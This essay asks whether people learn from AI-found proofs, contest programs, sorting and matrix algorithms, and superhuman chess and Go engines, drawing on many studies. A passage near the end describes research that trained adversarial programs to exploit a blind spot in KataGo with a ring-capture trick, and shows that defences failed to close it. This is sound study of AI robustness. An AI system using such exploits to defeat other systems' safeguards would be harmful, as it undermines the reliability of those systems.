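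No person yet seems to understand the whole Riemann proof, a point the Oxford mathematician James Maynard made, according to International Business Times. He said he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Alpöge warned that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. If Axiom's extension holds up, it would mean that a method can be useful elsewhere before anyone fully understands why it works.

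The best example of a person reusing a machine's idea predates the proof. Alpöge recognised Stepanov's method in an argument that OpenAI had published, although OpenAI hadn't presented it that way. He could make the connection because he had spent years learning any mathematics that might one day help with the Riemann hypothesis, so few other people could have learned the same thing from it.

### Whether an answer is enough

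Many mathematicians object to the way AI companies have been solving problems. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). The signatories, who include Tao and Maynard, argue that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. They also warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

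Four days later, the mathematician Henry Cohn made a related argument on Tao's blog, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026). In programming, "technical debt" is the extra work people have to do later because someone wrote code that runs but is hard to understand or change. Cohn applies the term to AI-generated proofs. He says AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and often produce "math slop", which may be correct and contain new ideas but is miserable to read. Human proofs often start out like this too, but mathematicians usually try to clean them up.

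Cohn contrasts this with the problem of finding the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, which he spent years on and Maryna Viazovska solved in 2016. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her proof gave other people so much to work with that he considers it a clear gain for everyone. Within about a week, Cohn, Viazovska and three colleagues used her method to solve the problem in 24 dimensions.

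The objection to answers without understanding is stronger for Navier–Stokes than for Riemann. Few people were waiting to use the fact that a specially designed force can make an idealised fluid blow up. The result is valuable mainly for how the blow-up happens, and this is where the mismatch between the code and the paper matters most. The complaint about haste and credit also applies to OpenAI's announcement, which came within days of the proof and led to a dispute about whose ideas the proof used.

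Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is much more useful, and people can rely on it without understanding theta lifts. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the generalized version holds, and Alpöge's proof covers the generalized version for a large family of functions. One of these theorems is about testing whether a number n is prime. A quick test checks whether a smaller number is a "witness", which proves that n isn't prime. If the generalized hypothesis is true, every odd n that isn't prime has a witness no larger than 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, about 106,000 quick tests are therefore certain to settle whether it is prime.

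This supports the view that publishing a correct answer adds to public knowledge even if nobody can explain it yet. Cohn would reply that people need understanding to know which facts are worth having. That is true of mathematics as a whole, but people had decided long before November that they wanted to know this fact.

The declaration's worry about fertile ground is harder to test after so little time. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If a machine finds the solution, that connection may be hard to find in millions of lines of code. So far mathematicians have looked for the ideas in machine-found proofs, as they did with the August result about zeros, instead of moving on. There is also some evidence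 that AI can help simplify the code it produces, because Sernau and Claude removed more than 99% of the original code in five days.

But the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, and most machine-found proofs won't get the same attention. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in one day. If one mathematician needed three months to digest each, the whole set would take about 180 years. Long human proofs also take time to digest, though on a smaller scale. *Understanding AI* reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and first shared months before Alpöge's announcement.

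As proofs become easier to find, people who can explain them should become more valuable. Rubinstein, Holtz and Lamzouri all drew on years of specialised knowledge to decide what mattered in an argument they hadn't found. But Cohn points out that mathematicians get less credit for improving a proof than for finding one, although he expects this to change, perhaps quickly.

Slijepčević hopes that people will eventually find a much better proof. Mathematicians call an argument a "Proof from the Book" if it is so elegant that it shows the real reason why something is true, and he says they agree that the current proof isn't one. Several other attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis are more elegant, but each is missing one or two pieces. His group is searching the theta tower for an idea that could complete one of them.

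## Have AI systems surpassed expert programmers, and can people learn from their code?

People often use programs without knowing how they work, so a program nobody understands is less disappointing than an unexplained proof. Programmers can still study machine-written code, and in contests they can compare it with their own.

### Programming contests

The ICPC World Finals is a five-hour contest for teams of three university students. In 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one in nine submissions.

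Google's Gemini solved 10 problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, including one that no student team solved. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain its solution to that problem in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. The task was to decide how far to open each duct in a network so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. Gemini's program gives every reservoir a priority, finds the best flow for those priorities, and searches for the priorities that make this best flow as small as possible. The minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that this solves the original problem.

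Suppose a pump can send 6 litres a minute to one reservoir or 3 to another of the same size, and can divide its time between them. If the reservoirs have priorities w and 1 − w, the best weighted flow is the larger of 6w and 3(1 − w). This is smallest at w = 1/3, where it equals 2, so the slower-filling reservoir can gain at most 2 litres a minute. The pump achieves this by spending a third of its time on the first reservoir. Anyone who follows this can use the same method on other problems that depend on the worst-off member of a group.

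Humans stayed ahead longer at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. In the heuristic division, contestants look for the best solution they can find to a problem too hard to solve perfectly. In 2025 Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's system by about 9.5% after ten hours, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions*. He had hardly slept during several contests over three days, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the algorithm division, where contestants need exact solutions.

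In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to favour humans, but Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the system's score (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the final ranking uses new inputs, so a program can't win by fitting the ones used for the provisional scores.

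In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system needed about three hours for one of the hardest. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the company's systems couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

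| Contest | AI system | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI, 12 problems | 11 problems |
| AtCoder heuristic, 2025 | OpenAI, 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| AtCoder algorithm, 2026 | OpenAI, 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| Informatics Olympiad, 2026 | Nvidia, 535.4 points | 498.27 points |

At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI's system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. A year later, an Nvidia system outscored every human contestant. The researchers ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, and kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). The Olympiad did not supervise the run. When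 the researchers later repeated it five times with a simpler procedure, the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the system usually, but not always, beats the best student.

### How the Nvidia system won

Nvidia's result is unusually informative because the researchers measured each stage of their method. They had a language model write 200 solutions to each problem in each of the first four rounds, and 1,000 in the fifth. After each round they submitted ten of the programs, and the model used the scores to improve its next attempts. The effort used up to 760 Nvidia chips at once.

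The model had learned by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. Ficek and colleagues didn't add reinforcement learning on programming problems because it would have cost too much for a model that size. They tested each training stage in turn on the 2025 Olympiad with a smaller model.

| Stage | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 130 |
| After imitating another model's solutions | 280 |
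| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With five rounds of submissions and feedback | 468 |

Reinforcement learning added 11 points, compared with 150 from imitation and 177 from the rounds of feedback, so we shouldn't assume that self-training is behind every contest win. But it may have contributed indirectly here, because the large model started from a version that had already gone through RLVR. Minaiev described OpenAI's AtCoder system only as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it, so its result is little evidence of whether self-training was the cause.

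### What contests leave out

A contest problem comes with a precise description and hidden tests. Contestants write a short program from scratch, and nobody has to maintain it afterward. Professional programmers mostly change large programs that other people wrote.

The Japanese contest ISUCON is somewhat closer to real work, because teams have eight hours to speed up an existing web service. In 2026 the service was a photo-sharing site on five servers, with users in three distant regions. One of the problem-setters explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026) that they put more into the problem than usual because they allowed any use of AI.

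Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code reportedly got the winning score in the ISUCON 2026 programming contest by working alone for the full eight hours. But laiso (2026) points out in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* that an experienced engineer had spent more than three months preparing the instructions and tools around it. Several of the decisive changes were well known, such as keeping data in memory instead of a database. ISUCON also gives every team a single score to raise, which most software projects lack.

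### Measuring longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI system can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A simple form of such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

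where t is the human time, h is the "50% time horizon" and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on half of 4-hour tasks and on 80% of 1-hour tasks. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 4 hours, or that it will reliably finish a task of that length.

The length of tasks that leading models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. But measuring that length requires some tasks that the models fail. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* acknowledged in January 2026 that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models. Understanding AI noted that METR's range of plausible values for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

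The choice of statistical method now matters too. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it relied on five selected tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

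In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Gains continued on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. One would expect this if the gains come largely from training with verifiers, although tasks that call for judgment may also be harder for other reasons.

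In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that even the improved measurements exaggerate what AI can do at work. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. Some gap is unsurprising because real tasks are messier than test tasks. But employees may also give the systems harder work as the systems improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

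### More code and less extra software

A direct way to measure AI's usefulness is to compare how long people take to finish work with and without it. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced open-source programmers. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models seem to speed programmers up, but METR could no longer measure the effect well because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task was a much less useful measure.

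AI speeds up coding more than it increases the amount of finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

A bottleneck could explain much of the difference. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The total work falls to

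0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, which allows 30% more releases in the same time. The remaining work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users.

Some of the speed may also be temporary. In a 2025 study of the AI coding tool Cursor, Hao He and colleagues compared hundreds of open-source projects that adopted it with similar projects that did not. The adopters added several times as much code in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and a measure of the code's complexity rose by about 41%, and both stayed higher. The researchers found that the extra warnings and complexity contributed to the later slowdown.

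### One instruction fewer

AI systems have also found better algorithms than the ones programmers were using. DeepMind's AlphaDev did this through self-training in the strict sense, without learning from examples of human code. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes how AlphaZero was adapted to write programs in assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor. Each move adds one instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs.

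AlphaDev searched for routines that sort a few numbers, which computers run constantly as part of larger sorts. The best human routine for three numbers had 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17. For five numbers, it reduced the number of instructions from 46 to 42.

Here is the saved instruction, in simplified form. P, Q and R are storage slots in the processor that hold three numbers A, B and C. An earlier part of the routine has put B and C in order, so B is never larger than C. The last column uses A = 5, B = 3 and C = 7.

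| Step | Instruction | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy R to S | S holds C | S = 7 |
| 2 | Compare P with R | | 5 is smaller than 7 |
| 3 | If P was larger, copy P to R | R holds the largest number | R = 7 |
| 4 | If P was smaller, copy P to S | S holds the smaller of A and C | S = 5 |
| 5 | Copy S to P | P holds the smaller of A and C | P = 5 |
| 6 | Compare S with Q | | 5 is larger than 3 |
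| 7 | If S was at least as large, copy Q to P | P holds the smallest number | P = 3 |
| 8 | If S was at least as large, copy S to Q | Q holds the middle number | Q = 5 |

AlphaDev's routine leaves out step 5 without changing the result. Without that step, P still holds A when step 7 begins. If S is at least as large as B, B is the smallest number and step 7 copies it into P. If S is smaller than B, it is also smaller than C, because B is never larger than C. S is the smaller of A and C, so it must equal A, which P already holds.

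People could check this argument by hand. Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++, and reviewers accepted them into the standard library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, where nobody had changed the corresponding routines for over a decade. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for five numbers but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Later in 2023 the programmer Cassio Neri published *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, with routines for three numbers that improved on the AI system's.

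Like AlphaZero, AlphaDev trained itself without human examples, and on a small scale it produced better routines than experts had written. This was possible because the programs had only a few dozen instructions and AlphaDev could test them thoroughly.

### Programs people can read

DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find algorithms by having a language model write variations on existing programs. A verifier scores the variations, and the best ones go back to the model as examples for the next round. The model's weights don't change, so this is search rather than self-training.

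FunSearch worked on a problem that resembles the card game SET. The problem uses lists of eight digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, at each position, their digits are either all the same or all different. The goal is to find the largest collection of lists that contains no line.

FunSearch didn't look for the collection directly. It looked for a function that gives each list a priority. A fixed program then goes through the lists in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. A very simple priority function is

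```python
def priority(v):
    return -v.count(2)
```

which puts lists with the fewest 2s first. The program keeps all 256 lists made only of 0s and 1s. These can't form a line, because three different lists must differ somewhere, and at that position they would need the digits 0, 1 and 2. Any list with a 2 in it would complete a line, so the program stops at 256. The best collection people had found had 496 lists. FunSearch's function, which is longer but still readable, produced 512, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

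Reading the code helped the researchers make further progress. In a program for a related problem, they noticed that certain groups of three positions could each be rotated without changing the solution. They then searched only for solutions with this symmetry, which made the search far smaller and led to better results for lists of many digits. This reached the highest of the four levels of learning, because people took an idea from a machine's program and used it elsewhere.

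AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers). The school method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of blocks, so using his method once on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* that their system had found a method with 48.

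The gain is larger for big matrices because the method can be repeated on blocks. Applied six times, it multiplies two 4,096×4,096 matrices with about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method ((48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88). Methods with only 46 multiplications had existed since 1970, but they can't be repeated this way because they assume that ab = ba, which is true of numbers but not of blocks.

AlphaEvolve's method needed complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, even for multiplying ordinary numbers. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic used mathematics they already understood to transform it into a version that needs only fractions and whole numbers. Fewer multiplications don't always make a program faster, because the extra additions and movement of data also take time.

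### Whether programmers learn while using AI

Most programmers encounter AI-written code in their daily work, where they can accept it as soon as it runs, and few will study a new sorting routine line by line. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a randomized experiment for Anthropic that tested how this affects learning.

In one experiment, researchers asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

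People who had the assistant write everything tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations or questioned the code it had written did much better. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these approaches, though, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would have learned over months of use.

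Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) found better results when they taught basic Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 and gave half of them a code generator during training. Those with the generator completed more of the exercises. They also did slightly better on a test without AI a week later, although the test difference could have been due to chance. The exercises required everyone to modify code by hand, so nobody could rely on the generator throughout.

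These studies tested whether people learn ordinary programming while using AI, not whether experts can learn from code that is better than their own. The best evidence on the second question is still individual cases such as FunSearch's symmetry.

### Using code without understanding it

A company can benefit from a program as soon as it works, whereas mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. Tests make it easy to put off understanding code, because passing them gives the programmer a reason to move on.

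Code that people don't understand becomes a problem when someone has to change it. Unlike a proven theorem, software needs updating for new users, machines and laws. A programmer who doesn't know why a line is there can't tell whether it is safe to remove. Another AI system can make the change, but someone still has to decide whether the new behaviour is right, and the old tests may not cover it.

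AlphaDev's routine can omit an instruction only because B is never larger than C. If a programmer reused it with A = 5, B = 7 and C = 3, it would return 5, 7 and 5, losing the 3. The LLVM library therefore includes a comment stating that the second and third numbers must already be in order. Someone could write that comment only because people had worked out why the routine was correct.

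## What did people learn from superhuman chess and Go programs?

Most evidence on what people learn from machine-found proofs and programs still comes from individual cases. Chess and Go provide much more evidence, because professionals have trained with superhuman programs for years and databases record the moves they played before and after they began.

### Go players improved after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it would have chosen itself. With both chances in percent, the quality of the player's decision is

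100 − (chance after the program's move − chance after the player's move)

If the program's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the decision scores 97.

The quality of human Go play had been fairly stable for decades, and it rose after superhuman programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds the improvement in games from 2018 to 2021, so it began about two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

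Players also made novel moves more often after superhuman AI appeared, and these moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers called a move novel if no earlier game in their records had followed the same moves up to and including that one. Players didn't necessarily invent these moves, because a professional who copied a new opening from a program would also be playing a move that appeared in no earlier human game.

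To test for copying, the researchers looked separately at moves that differed from the program's choice. These had improved too, and they accounted for more than half of the overall gain, so memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the improvement, although players certainly memorised some. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compared moves from 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The human moves matched the program's choices more and more often over the centuries, and the match rate rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public.

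A rise after 2016 could have other causes, such as a stronger generation of young players. Comparing players who could use the programs with players who couldn't gives better evidence that the programs caused the rise.

### Seeing a program's moves and asking it questions

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, made that comparison using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. On average, a player's chance of winning was 3.52 percentage points lower after their own move than it would have been after the program's choice. The researchers tracked this gap over three periods.

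| Period | What players could study | Gap in each player's first 50 moves |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to March 2016 | Human games | Starting level |
| March 2016 to October 2017 | Human games and AlphaGo's moves | Barely smaller |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | Also a free program, Leela Zero | Much smaller |

AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, so players had to guess the reasons for them. Leela Zero showed which moves it was evaluating in a position, the estimated chance of winning after each one, and how it predicted the game would continue.

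South Korean Go players doing military service provided a comparison group. Men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little access to the new programs. Their gap stayed roughly level after Leela Zero's release, while it shrank for players outside the army. This makes it less likely that a general trend in Go caused the improvement. But soldiers played in at most one tournament a month, which makes their results noisier, and they had less time to practise, which may explain part of the difference.

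Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not from its moves alone. But a different feature of Leela Zero may have helped them, because the percentages it displays don't explain its moves. Players could also use it to analyze any position, including their own mistakes, whereas DeepMind gave them only the games it chose to publish. The study can't separate the benefit of seeing the program's estimates from the benefit of choosing which positions to analyze.

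Players improved only in the early part of the game. From each player's 51st move to the 140th, the gap was about the same as before AlphaGo. The researchers suggest that these later positions are too complicated and vary too much between games. A professional can prepare an opening and play it many times, but may never see a particular middle-game position again.

The measure also has a weakness, because players learned from Leela Zero and were also scored by it. A player who chose the moves it rated highly would score better even where those ratings were wrong. This probably matters little in ordinary positions, since Leela Zero was much stronger than any human.

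Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves by professional players. The players made fewer and smaller errors. The quality of their moves improved by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

### Why the best chess players gained less

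Chess players had no such sudden improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with Stockfish's choices. The moves came from the games of each year's 20 best players, 20 best juniors and 20 best players over 65.

The top players became gradually more accurate over the four decades. The best juniors improved abruptly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet gave them access to strong programs and large collections of games. But the neural-network programs that appeared in the late 2010s had no visible effect on the best players.

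Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, called AlphaZero his "hero" and said it had made his playing style very different. He went unbeaten in 125 games against top opponents between 2018 and 2020. Yet his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than in his best years, around 2012 and 2013. He may have learned a style that is hard for people to play against but no closer to Stockfish's choices.

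The most likely explanation for the difference between the games is that Go players had more left to learn. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the best Go program before AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,000, compared with almost 4,000 for the best human. A few years later, programs were above 5,000, so Go players could suddenly learn from far stronger play than any they had seen before. Chess players had been training with superhuman programs since the mid-2000s, and the new chess programs were less than 30 points stronger than the earlier ones.

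The chess study may also have missed some of what players learned. It left out the first ten moves of every game because top players know them by heart, but Go players improved most in the opening.

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

These players learned from what programs showed on the screen. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) instead looked inside AlphaZero's neural network to see whether it contained ideas that chess players already had. One of the researchers was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

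AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 stages, and each stage produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers tried to read a human concept from these numbers with a simple formula called a linear probe:

g(z) = w · z + b

They adjusted w and b until g(z) matched the concept as closely as possible on about 100,000 positions, then tested the formula on 30,000 others. Suppose the list had only two numbers, (4, 1) when the player was three pawns ahead and (2, 3) when the player was one pawn behind. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the formula gives 4 − 1 = 3 and 2 − 3 = −1, both correct. If the formula also works on new positions, the network's numbers contain information about who is ahead.

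The probes found many human concepts, including threats, whether the king is in check, and how freely the pieces can move. AlphaZero was not trained on human games, and the same probes did much worse on an untrained network, so it must have acquired these concepts through self-play. It first learned values for the pieces, which approached those that beginners learn from books, and later learned the importance of mobility and a safe king.

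AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, though, while that of human players widened over time. White has 20 possible first moves. At the start of training, AlphaZero gave them nearly equal probability, which corresponds to an entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. By the end, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven moves. For human players, it rose from 0.33 bits in games before 1800 to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century, or from the equivalent of little more than one move to nearly four.

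AlphaZero's choice of moves also varied between training runs. In one popular opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Of four separately trained copies, two gave about 90% probability to one reply and two gave nearly as much to the other. A player who studied only one copy might conclude that the other reply was bad.

Probes have two main limitations. First, they can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. For example, probes could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from the early stages of AlphaZero's network, but the measure had almost no influence on AlphaZero's evaluation. Second, probes find only what researchers think to look for. Their accuracy on most concepts stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later stages were either choosing moves or computing something that wasn't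 on the list of human concepts. Another method found patterns in those stages, but the researchers couldn't explain most of them.

### Finding concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what those probes had missed. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 rating points, so whatever separated them was something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

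For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line that it had rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's numbers that told the two apart:

make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, with v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the rejected one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping this sum small makes most entries zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers. In practice the method also has to exclude an all-zero v, which would meet the condition without distinguishing the two lines. If z⁺ = (3, 1) and z⁻ = (1, 2), then v = (1, 0) works because 3 is larger than 1, while v = (0, 1) fails because 1 is smaller than 2.

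This produced many directions, but most were useless for teaching. Some applied to only one position, and others represented ideas chess players already knew. The researchers filtered the directions in two ways.

To test whether a concept could be taught, they first found positions that illustrated it. They then looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of those positions. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much faster than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it was learning something specific to the concept.

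To test whether a concept was new, the researchers compared how well they could reconstruct v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave a better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of 1,000 initial concepts. This tests novelty only indirectly, because grandmasters may know ideas that rarely appear in their games.

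### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then worked with four of the world's best grandmasters, who all held or had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, which were still not explained to them.

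| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn could attack it, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing.

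The results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be about a 5% chance of at least eight rises in ten changes.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. When the student was a program, Schut and colleagues compared teaching a concept with teaching random positions, but they didn't do this with the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen solutions, a grandmaster might simply have realised that the answers tended to be quiet, strange-looking moves and started looking for those. The researchers acknowledge this, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

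If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they reached the highest level of learning (applying an idea in new situations), even though no one could say exactly what the concepts were. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but they say this description may be incomplete. A chess player can win with a good move without being able to explain it, but a mathematician has to state any idea used in a proof.

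### How people learned to beat superhuman Go programs

People have also learned how to exploit the programs' mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Although human amateurs could easily beat their program, it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

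A player in Go captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost a huge number of stones at once.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied these games and learned the trick. He then won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero. This is one of the clearest cases of a person learning from a machine's solution. He could learn the plan because it is simple enough to describe in a few sentences.

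Self-play probably left this gap because both sides had the same weakness. A copy of KataGo that doesn't detect when a ring is in danger won't try to capture one, so neither copy loses that way and training doesn't correct the mistake. A program can therefore be far better than every human in normal games and still lose to an amateur who steers it into positions that didn't come up in training.

This weakness has been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added examples of the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers repeatedly trained new attackers and then trained KataGo against them. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%,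 81% and 78% of their games against the three programs. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

### What carries over to proofs and programs

The Go results suggest that experts can learn a lot from a superhuman system if they can question it freely. Mathematicians who read OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof were in a position more like that of Go players in 2016, because OpenAI published the proof but not the model that found it. They could ask other models about the proof, but those models might explain it wrongly.

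A Go player can also test an idea from a program immediately. The program shows how much a move raises or lowers the chance of winning, and the player can try another move a second later. Bilalić and colleagues note that successful learning normally requires this kind of immediate feedback. Lean responds quickly too, but someone who tries to replace the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof with something simpler may need months to write out the new argument. If Lean rejects it, the rejection won't show whether the idea was nearly right. Lean also can't test whether a reader understands why the original proof works.

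Programs fall somewhere in between. A programmer can run a borrowed sorting routine and time it within minutes, much as a Go player tries out a move. Finding out whether a borrowed design makes a large system easier to maintain takes much longer, and by then many other things have changed.

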